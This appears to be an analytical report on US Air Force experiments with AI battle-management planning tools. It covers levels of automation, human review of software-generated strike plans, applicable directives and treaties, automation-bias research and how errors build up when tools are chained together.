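No human staff wrote briefs for that test, so people might score higher or lower than 62%. The models also worked from a single prompt, without the search programs and simulations that a planning tool can add. In the simulated air attacks, Huang and colleagues raised the success rate from 72% to 86% by dividing the planning among several AI agents instead of asking one model for a complete plan. The Air Force could measure progress since 2025 directly by giving current models the original DASH 3 briefing package, without the winning company's preparation, and having the same assessors score the plans.

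## Deciding which choices stay with people

Even if nearly all of a tool's plans would work, somebody has to choose one and take responsibility for the result. Software can take over that choice to different degrees. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles, but five are enough for battle management.

| Level | What the software does when a tasking arrives to jam a radar | What is left for the battle manager |
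|---|---|---|
| Lists options | Shows the workable plans | Compare them and choose |
| Ranks options | Shows the plans in order of merit | Choose, probably from near the top |
| Recommends one | Shows a single plan | Accept it, reject it or ask for another |
| Acts unless stopped | Announces a plan and sends the order after a minute | Cancel it in time |
| Acts alone | Sends the order and reports afterwards | Set limits beforehand and deal with the results |

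The difference between software that recommends a plan and software that acts unless stopped becomes clear when people are busy. Suppose one battle manager receives 20 taskings in an hour, about the rate in DASH 2, and needs five minutes to check each plan, which leaves time for only 12. If the software only recommends, the other eight plans wait, and some targets may escape. If it acts unless stopped, those eight go ahead without anyone checking them.

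### Where the Las Vegas tools fall on the scale

No published account describes a tool that sent an order without a person's approval, so the DASH tools appear to belong in the top three rows.

| Event | What the published accounts describe | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint week, 2024 | Some software "made the decision for the human" | Recommends one |
| DASH 1 | Recommended effects that respect the rules of engagement | Lists; no mention of ranking |
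| DASH 2 | A ranked list, often with reasons, from which the battle manager chose | Ranks |
| DASH 3 | Several plans, which operators treated as a starting point | Lists; no mention of ranking |
| MASH | One tool recommended actions, another ranked effectors and another built plans in that order | Ranks |
| July 2026 | Software processed data and people decided | Too little detail to say |

DASH 2 is the clearest case because operators told DefenseScoop what they saw on the screen. The 2024 entry is a guess, because Cannon did not say whether an operator had to approve the software's decision.

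A single label also leaves out a lot about MASH, where each tool passed its output to the next. Henley did not report whether a person approved each output before the next tool started. If nobody did, the first two tools acted on their own during planning, even though the crew saw a list at the end. Carlos Dye, who led the military software team at MASH, said its approach left the operator in control of the final tactical decisions, but he did not mention the earlier ones.

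A "human in the loop" normally approves each action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" watches a system that acts unless the human stops it. Ohlund used the terms differently when he spoke to SIGNAL Media. He said a person in the loop helps to develop the decision, while a person on the loop receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and then makes "some final decisions". By that definition, the DASH 2 tools were already close to "on the loop", although most engineers would say they kept a human in the loop. Ohlund did not say who would make the remaining final decisions.

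### What officials say people will keep

Zall wants people to keep making moral decisions and devising creative solutions. He told DefenseScoop that AI should do most of the computation so that people have more time for both. Zall said in Brown's article that developers could use his model to find places where machines can "take on decision-making roles".

Moral choices aren't always easy to recognize. Assigning a tanker may decide whether a pilot survives if the tanker was due to refuel a rescue helicopter, even though the task looks like a routine calculation. Software that has data only on the tanker's schedule would treat this assignment like any other. Someone has to specify in advance which conflicts the software should hand to a person.

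After DASH 2, Claude told reporters that a human would have to be in the loop "for the foreseeable future", both to make sure plans were viable and to make the decision, Breaking Defense reported. The first reason weakens as software improves. In DASH 3, which was already under way when he spoke, the best tool's plans were valid about twice as often as people's. The second reason would still apply if a tool made no errors. He told The War Zone that, even with a lot of automation, a human must at some point decide that "this is the right thing to do".

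Ohlund, who compares battle managers to staff officers, wants computers to package the options for the general and account for every possible effect from every service. Breaking Defense similarly described the aim as an AI staff officer rather than an AI commander that orders the use of lethal force. The general would then choose from a list that software, and then a battle manager, had narrowed.

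Finney promised that a human will always make the final decision, but software could still make dozens of smaller ones first. In the Transformational Model, even matching one jammer to one radar counts as a decision. Cannon welcomed the software that decided for the human as a step towards a "machine teammate", but he did not imply that software should order an attack.

The limits on the machine are still unsettled. Before the 2026 experiments, Ohlund said the work would help senior leaders understand the moral and ethical lines and decide what limits to impose. He added that the Air Force was "not there fully".

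### An option that never reaches the screen

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) place analytic tools, which aggregate data and detect patterns, at the least autonomous end of a spectrum. Even these tools can settle a question before anyone sees it.

In the example of the drifting supply ship, the software rejected three of the eight aircraft that could jam the coastal radar because they would have to fly within missile range. Suppose one of those three is uncrewed. The developer wrote the range limit to protect aircrews, and nobody thought to exempt uncrewed aircraft, so the limit removed all 30 of that aircraft's remaining combinations of route, refuelling plan and start time.

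At close range, the uncrewed jammer would have had a 92% chance of keeping the ship hidden, but the best plan on the screen has an 80% chance. The battle manager reads the top few plans and sends three to the general, who picks the best. Both use their judgement, and a human makes the final decision. But the general would gladly have risked an uncrewed aircraft to improve the odds for the ship's crew, and never learns that this was possible because the developer had, in effect, made that choice months earlier.

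Ranking can do the same thing less completely. If the software had kept the uncrewed jammer but penalized the loss of an aircraft heavily, the plan might have ranked 40th, and a crew with time to read only five plans would not have seen it.

Human staffs also leave out options. A general without AI might see three options because the staff thought of only four, so software that considers hundreds could still widen the choice. However, the general can ask a staff officer what was left out and why. An officer who knows the general well may also guess when a rule deserves an exception, while a faulty software rule removes the same option for every crew that uses the tool.

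Cannon anticipated part of this problem in 2024, when he said the machine should not ignore good options. The software could separate prohibitions, such as the rules of engagement, from preferences, such as keeping aircraft out of missile range. It would delete plans that break a prohibition but only mark down those that go against a preference. It could also show a line that takes a few seconds to read, such as "90 plans removed: inside missile range," and let the battle manager restore those plans.

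Zall's description of the future battle network raises the same issue. He told DefenseScoop that battle managers would work with their normal tools while other services ran "behind the glass, mostly transparent to them" and offered options that counterbalance human biases. Engineers often call software transparent when the user doesn't notice it, but in debates about AI policy the word means that people can see how a system reached its answer.

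Having software correct a crew's bias without telling them works well when the preference is a mistake, such as considering only aircraft and forgetting satellites. But crews have good reasons for some habits. A crew may prefer a particular surveillance aircraft because its data link has been reliable all week, which isn't recorded in any spreadsheet. If the software moves that aircraft down the list without telling the crew, they have no reason to explain their preference. Showing the crew's first choice beside the software's would still challenge the habit, and would let the crew defend it.

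### Does the Pentagon's weapons directive cover a planning aid?

The main US rule on human control is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide.

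That version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify those levels. The US government told United Nations talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the circumstances and even between functions of the same weapon, and that judgement does not require manual control. For example, a ship's captain may switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, because no person could approve each shot in time. The captain exercises judgement by deciding when to switch it on and what it may fire at.

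Officials have described the 2023 directive in conflicting ways. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Pentagon read it as allowing human judgement to take the place of a human being. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the newspaper he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. In 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Martell's account is closer to the text, which permits some weapons to select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

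The DASH tools almost certainly fall outside the directive, because it covers functions in weapon systems and the tools only display plans on a screen. Even within a weapon, the directive allows software to find and prioritise targets, as long as an operator selects the ones to engage. A planning tool would be more likely to come under the directive if someone connected it directly to weapons, so that software picked a target and a missile launched with no operator in between.

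Under the directive, many weapons that would select and engage targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require this review for a tool that picks the same targets and shows them to a person, however little time that person has to decide.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the software kill chain should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions and warns that people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare". CSIS is right that software can shape an attack without being part of a missile, but treating every planning aid as a weapon would subject a tanker-scheduling program to the same review as the missile. A narrower rule could cover software that removes or ranks targets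 and weapons before a person sees them.

Congress may bring planning under the same standard. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported in mid-2026, before the bill had reached the Senate floor. The bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve. Senator Mark Kelly also added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

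NSPM-11 is broader than the directive because it concerns AI across the national security agencies. According to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it requires fielded systems to be steerable and controllable, and commanders to remain accountable. A finished DASH tool would have to meet these requirements, although the summary includes no test for them.

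The memorandum also limits what companies can do to keep people in charge. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A company that kept insisting that a person approve every strike planned with its tool would risk losing its contract, so the military would have to set and enforce that limit itself.

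### Duties that remain with the commander

The law of war places duties on people, whatever software they use. Those who plan or order an attack must direct it only at military targets. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

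A commander can carry out these duties only with the facts available. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. NOTUS does not say that AI chose the target, but the case shows that an error can enter the data long before anyone approves a strike, and that the person approving it may see too little to catch the error.

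Hidden options create a harder legal problem, because lawyers generally judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A tool might find a plan that would achieve the same military result with half the expected civilian harm, but rank it 40th. The information would be in the system, but nobody could read that far before the decision was due. The published accounts of the DASH series don't address such a case. A sensible precaution would be to always display the workable plan with the lowest expected civilian harm, whatever its rank.

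### Allies in the room

Royal Canadian Air Force battle managers worked with Americans in DASH 1, and Canadians and Britons served as operators in DASH 3. Capt. Dennis Williams, one of the Canadians, told Henley that DASH 3 used a coalition-led scenario. The four allied nations at MASH only observed.

Keeping the work unclassified made this much easier, because the United States has to approve the release of classified weapons data to each foreign country. Finney told Henley that the low security barrier was intentional.

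However, unclassified scenarios leave out many of the differences between allies. Countries usually classify their detailed rules of engagement, so organisers tend to invent one set of rules for everyone.

The three countries' public policies use similar wording. Since 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. Its ethical principles also require clear human responsibility and defined means of human control for AI-enabled systems generally, which would include a planning aid. In its 2017 defence policy, Canada promised "appropriate human involvement" in the use of capabilities that can exert lethal force. That wording clearly covers weapons, but it may not cover software that helps plan their use.

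Their legal obligations differ more. Britain and Canada are parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, but the United States is not. When several military targets offer a similar advantage, the protocol requires an attacker to choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. The United States has said that this rule is not binding under customary international law.

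Suppose destroying either of two radars would open the same route for a bomber. One is beside a village and easy to reach, while the other is in empty country and reaching it requires a tanker. A tool that strongly favors plans using fewer resources may rank the first radar at the top and not show the second. A British or Canadian officer who accepted that plan could break a treaty obligation without knowing the second radar was an option.

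As a safeguard, countries often post an officer at coalition headquarters, known as a red card holder, who can refuse missions that national rules forbid. But the officer can reject only plans that someone presents, and software that produces hundreds of plans could overwhelm one person. The software would need data on which country owns each aircraft and which rules apply to it.

Nothing published suggests that any of the experiments tested rules that differed between countries. The tools in DASH 1 had to follow rules of engagement, and the rules changed partway through the July 2026 scenario, but the accounts of both mention no national differences.

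The Air Force could run such a test without classified material by giving American, British and Canadian crews invented rules that differ on one point, such as the choice between the two radars. Assessors would check whether the tool offered each crew only the missions that crew's rules allowed, and whether it showed a mixed crew why one country's aircraft could fly a mission that another's could not.

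## Checking whether people catch the software's mistakes

A battle manager who has the final say can still approve a bad plan. When software gives advice, people usually worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, but refusing good advice can be just as harmful. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overruling the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). A useful check has to stop bad plans without rejecting too many good ones.

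### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time, knowledge of the forces involved, access to the reasons behind an option, and the freedom to refuse it.

At MASH, people may have had enough time to check the software's work. Capt. Adam Sochia said in a statement to DefenseScoop that one tasking took his team 50 minutes to an hour unaided, and with a tool the team finished five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes per tasking, which leaves room for a five-minute check if commanders don't fill the saved time with more taskings. But time doesn't guarantee a good check. In the experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated longer when more depended on their decision, yet they tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often.

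It is harder to give crews the knowledge they need to catch mistakes. The tools help most when they suggest space, cyber and naval options, but Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger admitted at DASH 2 that Air Force crews know least about these. For example, the software might propose using a satellite to check whether a radar has moved, even though the satellite will pass overhead 40 minutes too late. Mucheberger would probably spot the same mistake in a plan for an aircraft he knows, but he may not know enough about satellites to spot it here.

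Specialists can help catch mistakes. Space Force members joined the crews at MASH and told developers about flaws in the tools' logic. But one space specialist could fall behind. If 20 taskings arrive in an hour and each check takes five minutes, checking the ones that involve space takes about 35 minutes when they are a third of the total and more than an hour when they are two thirds.

The reviewer also needs to see the facts behind a plan, such as the tanker's schedule and the age of the weather report. An infrared weapon proposed for a cloudy day looks fine to someone who sees only its name and a score. Knowing about the tool in general helps too. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) found that in a simulated reconnaissance task with 60 people, the most valuable information was how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than its human partner.

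How free officers are to reject the software's plans depends mostly on their commander. If they have to justify every rejection but no approvals, they will approve more plans. Pressure to produce a plan at once, as in DASH 3, can also make rejecting the whole list feel like failing the task.

### What the Air Force has said about workload and trust

The Department of War published no figures from the workload and teamwork data that researchers collected during DASH 2. A photograph by Henley shows researchers analysing workload data at the July 2026 experiment. Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on that event, told Henley, without giving figures, that it had shown a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental capacity.

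Even a very small study can publish workload scores. Dantas and colleagues asked their four Brazilian analysts to write a target report by hand and rate the work on seven-point scales. Mental demand averaged 6.0 and effort averaged 5.0. These scores are only a baseline, because nobody used AI for the report. A lower score with AI would be ambiguous, because people also find the job easier when they stop checking. Workload scores are much more informative alongside a count of the errors that people caught.

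First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an operator in DASH 3, told Henley that she had doubted AI could help with something as difficult and nuanced as building courses of action, but that the "about 80% solutions" she got from the tools increased her trust. Henley wrote that trust among the operators rose steadily as they gained experience, but did not say whether anyone had measured it.

Nguyen noticed that the plans were imperfect, which is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on what the other 20% was. If the software left the data link blank, she could see the gap and fill it. A plan that looks finished but sends a jammer to its tanker at the wrong time is more dangerous, because nothing prompts her to check it. The Air Force has not said how many faulty plans the operators caught or missed.

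### Why trust has to follow accuracy

Trust makes people more likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who trusted the AI more were better at following its correct advice but worse at rejecting its incorrect advice. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* therefore proposes judging people by whether their reliance changes with the quality of the advice, rather than by how much they trust it.

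DASH 3 had seven tools, so it was a good opportunity to test whether operators' trust depended on the tools' accuracy. The Air Force could have asked operators how much they trusted each tool they used, then compared their answers with the percentage of that tool's options that were valid. If operators trusted the most accurate tool no more than the least accurate, their growing trust came from something other than accuracy, perhaps from getting to know the developers.

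Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A tool that improves from 70% to 97% valid plans will produce far fewer bad ones, but a crew may be less likely to catch each bad plan.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The closest military evidence comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries,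 who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier scenarios, where looking carefully was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the risk because they include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

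The paper also reports that cadets refused correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures probably overstate resistance to AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures reliance only where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, since otherwise there is nothing to change. The West Point count appears to include cases where the two agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier scenarios each and AI advice in four ninths of them, including those cases would give about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the paper. If so, a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having refused good advice.

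Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of trials when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when the source was still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that trained users would use a tool's test record if they could see it. The cadets also knew the task better, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the civilians' 52%, which is close to guessing. The gap in automation bias between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but the experiment could not show what caused it. Battle managers have more experience than cadets, but they may be closer to the civilians when judging an unfamiliar cyber option.

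The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults, published in 2024. In that study, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those with the least tended to distrust AI and those with the most were better calibrated. A short introduction to a tool may therefore make people confident before they have learned to judge its output. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, also from 2024, found that entirely random AI feedback reduced people's accuracy by about 20% in two experiments with simulated targets.

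Neither study shows how time pressure affects experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI predictions. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led an expert to change an estimate that had been correct. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because people moved further towards the AI's number. In battle management, hurried crews could similarly accept about as many bad plans as unhurried crews but fix fewer of the faults in them.

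Fatigue may also matter. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* found that, in a simulated search for undersea threats, automatic cues pointing to possible targets did not improve performance while people were alert. Tired people became more confident in their false alarms. The 45-minute simulations in DASH 2 were probably too short to reveal similar effects of fatigue.

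### Does a person improve on the software?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

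An earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), helps to explain this, though it mostly covers older kinds of AI. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.23 (Hedges' g). Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

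One of the studies they reviewed shows the contrast well, because it used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong, but people who were bad at spotting fake reviews could not, and they overruled the AI when it was right.

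DASH 3 looks more like the hotel reviews, because the best tool's options were valid twice as often as people's. If the same crews had checked that tool's plans under the same conditions, they might have made them worse. That is a reason to give crews better information and more familiar work, but not to remove them, because they may know things that the software's data leave out and the commander remains responsible for the result. A 2022 National Academies report on human-AI teaming, requested by the Air Force Research Laboratory, concluded that people would have to manage AI carefully in complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future.

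The 2026 review suggests that dividing a decision between people and AI works better than having both make the whole decision. Gains were larger where they handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this association may have other causes. For example, a battle manager could leave fuel and range to the software and concentrate on whether the reports are believable and whether the plan serves the commander's aim.

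### A careful reviewer and a hurried one

Suppose the software produces 100 options, of which 10 are bad. The numbers are invented.

| | No review | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad options rejected | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Good options rejected | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Options passed | 100 | 85 | 96 |
| Bad options among those passed | 10 (10%) | 4 (4.7%) | 8 (8.3%) |

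The hurried review achieves little, but it would look respectable in a report because a human approved every option used and half of the refusals were correct. Only 40% of the careful reviewer's refusals were correct (6 of 15), so a commander who judged reviewers by that percentage would wrongly favor the hurried one.

The nine good options the careful reviewer lost matter little if each problem has other good options, but they matter a great deal if one of them was the only way to save a crew.

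Careful checking becomes harder to sustain as the tool improves. Suppose only three of the 100 plans are bad, and the careful reviewer catches the same share of bad plans and wrongly rejects the same share of good ones as before. The reviewer then stops about two bad plans and loses about ten good ones. About five in six rejections are mistakes, and a reviewer who learns this may stop rejecting anything. The check is still worthwhile if passing a bad plan does more than about five times as much harm as losing a good one, which is probably true when a bad plan can lead to the loss of an aircraft and a good one has a close substitute.

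### Interface choices and what they cost

The table estimates how much time each design choice would add to or cut from a tasking. Only the range for a full plan comes from the experiments, and it spans Senior Airman Carranza's and Maj. Gen. Claude's times for unaided planning in DASH 2.

| Design choice | Assumption | Time per tasking |
|---|---|---|
| Three options on screen instead of ten | 30 seconds to look over each | Saves 3 min 30 s |
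| Stated reasons | 20 seconds to read for each of three options | Adds 1 min |
| The person's full plan first | As long as planning without software | Adds 10 to 16 min |
| The person's rough plan first | Names an aircraft, a route and the main danger | Adds 1 min |
| Planted errors | One per 20 real plans, five minutes to check | Adds 15 s on average |
| Record of refusals | One choice from a menu and a short reason | Adds 10 s |

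Apart from the full plan, all the additions together take less time than the shorter list saves.

This arithmetic is the main argument for showing fewer options, though crews would still need a way to open the rest of the list. The best list length may also vary by decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the effectiveness of AI support depends on the task, and recommends judging it by people's performance and recovery from errors as well as their confidence. The Air Force could try lists of three, five and ten options and count the bad plans that crews approve with each.

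The evidence on **stated reasons** conflicts. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in their 2026 review they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and did not improve accuracy. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down. DefenseScoop reported that the reasons shown beside the rankings in DASH 2 gave battle managers more confidence, but greater confidence is the wrong goal if it comes from good prose. Unlike a paragraph arguing for the weapon, "Needs a clear view of the target; cloud report is 50 minutes old" gives a crew something to check.

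Software can also show how uncertain it is. In a randomised trial with pharmacists, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, an AI that showed its uncertainty made pharmacists more likely to reject correctly filled prescriptions, even when it recommended accepting them. An AI that didn't show its uncertainty led some pharmacists to miss errors that the AI had also missed. Showing uncertainty may therefore make hurried reviewers more careful, but also more likely to reject good options.

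Asking for **the person's own plan first** makes people think before they see the software's answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions such "cognitive forcing functions" among the remedies for over-reliance, but they may not suit a busy crew. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision. Writing a full plan would also use up all the time that the software saved. A rough plan would take less time and still show what the crew knew before the software influenced them. To save more time, the software could display its advice only when it differs from the rough plan. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this arrangement on people comparing photographs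 of faces. The drawback is that nobody looks again when the person and the software make the same mistake.

**Planted errors** directly measure how well a crew checks the software's plans. Organisers add plans with known faults to the list and count how many the crew rejects, as airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The West Point experiment used the same principle. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that occasional errors may also keep people alert, though nobody appears to have tested this on battle managers. A crew that caught six of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 30% to over 80%, so organisers would have to pool results from several crews. If the crews together caught 60 of 100, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%. Planted errors should be used only in training and experiments, because in a real operation a faulty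 plan that the crew missed could become an order.

**Records of refusals** are the easiest check to set up. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the equivalent for air traffic controllers, who can accept, override or modify a recommendation while the system logs every action. With a log of battle managers' decisions, developers could see which faults recur, and commanders could see which crews never refuse anything. The log would not reveal the bad plans that crews accepted, so experts would also have to examine a sample of approvals. The sample must not be too small. If experts picked 20 of the hurried reviewer's 96 approved options at random, they would miss all eight bad ones about one time in seven.

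## Moving from a laboratory result to an advantage over an enemy

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. He told SIGNAL Media that his team had "just grasped the edge" of generating courses of action. Several steps remain before crews could use these prototypes in a war.

| Step | What a DASH experiment leaves undone | Public progress by early December 2026 |
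|---|---|---|
| Join the tools together | Each tool makes one decision | MASH linked three |
| Connect them to classified data | The tools use unclassified stand-ins | A stated plan, but no announced move |
| Test them independently | The programme scores its own experiments | No announced test |
| Train crews | Developers are in the room to help | No announced course |
| Buy and install them | Companies bring prototypes | No announced contract for a DASH tool |

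### MASH and the orchestrator

MASH dealt with the first step in May 2026. The 2025 experiments had tested tools for three decisions separately. DefenseScoop reported that each simulation at MASH ran three tools built by different companies, one for each decision.

Companies often describe the same thing in different ways. For the drifting supply ship, the first tool might specify "suppression" of the radar from minute 120, while the second accepts only "jamming" and a clock time. The Air Force Research Laboratory's government-owned orchestrator passes data between such tools. Ohlund told Henley that it also lets companies exchange metadata, such as the source and age of a report, and ontologies. An ontology is an agreed list of the kinds of things in the data and how they relate, so that every tool treats a jammer as something an aircraft must carry.

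Connecting seven tools directly to one another would take 21 links, each of which someone would have to write and maintain. An orchestrator reduces that to seven, one for each tool. The government can also replace one company's tool without rebuilding the others. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that officials had worried about depending on a single supplier because of the Pentagon's use of one contractor's AI software in other experiments.

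Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's work on MASH, said operators saw the same interface whichever company's software was running. This makes the tools easier to learn, but it may also hide which tool produced a plan. The screen should show the tool's name and track record so that a crew can decide how much to trust it.

The most useful result came from Capt. Adam Sochia, who reported that his team could use a tool to complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. He counted finished taskings rather than generated options, so his figure is closer to what a commander needs than most of the 2025 figures. But it covers only one crew, a week of practice may explain some of the gain, and nobody has published a score for the extra plans.

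Frost told Henley that the volume and quality of submitted courses of action rose remarkably in the second week, but gave no figures. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was ongoing and that "initial trends" matched earlier successes. No fuller results appear to have come out since.

### How errors build up along a chain

If three linked tools are each right 90% of the time and their failures are independent, the whole chain is right about 73% of the time (0.9³). The chain's accuracy rises to 90% if the tools always fail on the same problems, perhaps because all three rely on the same wrong report, and falls to 70% if no two tools ever fail on the same problem.

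Longer chains of decisions need much more accurate tools. If all 13 battle management decisions were linked, a tool that was right 90% of the time at each step would produce about one error-free plan in four, and a tool that was right 97% of the time would produce about two in three. For 90% of plans to be free of errors, each step would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

A mistake at the start of the chain is also hard to see at the end, because the rest of the plan is consistent with it. If the first tool mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat, the second will choose a good weapon to use against it and the third will find a safe route for the weapon.

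Checks between the steps reduce both problems. If a check after each tool catches six faults in ten and somebody corrects them, the reliability of each step rises from 90% to 96% and that of the whole chain from 73% to about 88%. A single check at the end would have to catch the same share of faults to do as well, and it probably wouldn't. As in the fishing boat example, a reviewer at that point has a route, a tanker and a weapon to examine, and may never ask what the target is.

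Checking software should use different data from the tools it checks, because otherwise it will repeat their errors. People are probably most useful after the first decision, when the list is short and the question is whether the effect is worth producing.

### What Capstone 2025 added

ShOC-N's capstones test software that is closer to use than the future tools explored in the DASH events. Capstone 2025, held 17 to 21 November, included the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, as well as Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*. Much of the software came from Palantir, including the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staffs find and choose targets. Another Palantir tool, Maverick, was meant to automate "match effectors", the decision tested in DASH 2.

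Participants replanned missions when conditions changed and chose targets at short notice. Finney said the organisers made the scenario harder with more numerous and more capable threats, bad weather, shortages of aircraft and weapons, and closed air bases. These conditions test whether a force can carry out its plans, which the published DASH figures don't measure.

Much of the progress Finney described was in moving data. Maven became able to receive J-series messages, a standard format for tactical data links, and the team worked on aligning data passed between the Marines, Army and Air Force. Lt. Col. Corey Ellsworth, who leads integration for the ABMS team, later called the MASH software "directly translatable" to the other services. The Capstone experience suggests that those services' data will need a lot of work before they can use the software. DefenseScoop's account includes no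 times, error rates or comparison with unaided crews.

An earlier ShOC-N event came closer to such a comparison. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) reports that, in June 2025, targeting teams compared recommendations from an AI application in Maven with choices operators had made without it. The lead planner, Capt. Abby Brown, said the scenario put accuracy ahead of quantity. Henley wrote that the differences showed the value of human intuition and experience, but did not report how often the AI application or the operators were right.

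### Classified data, testing, training and money

Getting software approved for classified networks is slow, and so is moving data between them. GAO found that analysts in operations centres often read data on one system and type it into another, partly because the systems hold data at different classification levels. Even a planning tool that needs only eight seconds can't start until an analyst has retyped the data it uses, such as the tanker schedule. Military departments can classify data but can't always authorise its transfer between levels, which officials blamed for some of the longest delays.

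Working with allies makes this harder. The United States may share data with both Australia and Japan, but if those two have no agreement with each other, they can't use the same network.

Ellsworth said after the July 2026 experiment that the team had built its framework so that successful tools could move to classified networks. Once tools move there, someone should repeat the comparison with real weapons data, because the tool that scored 97% in DASH 3 used clean stand-ins for that data. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center is the natural choice to run the test because it evaluates new systems independently of the offices that buy them, but no published account of the DASH series mentions a role for it.

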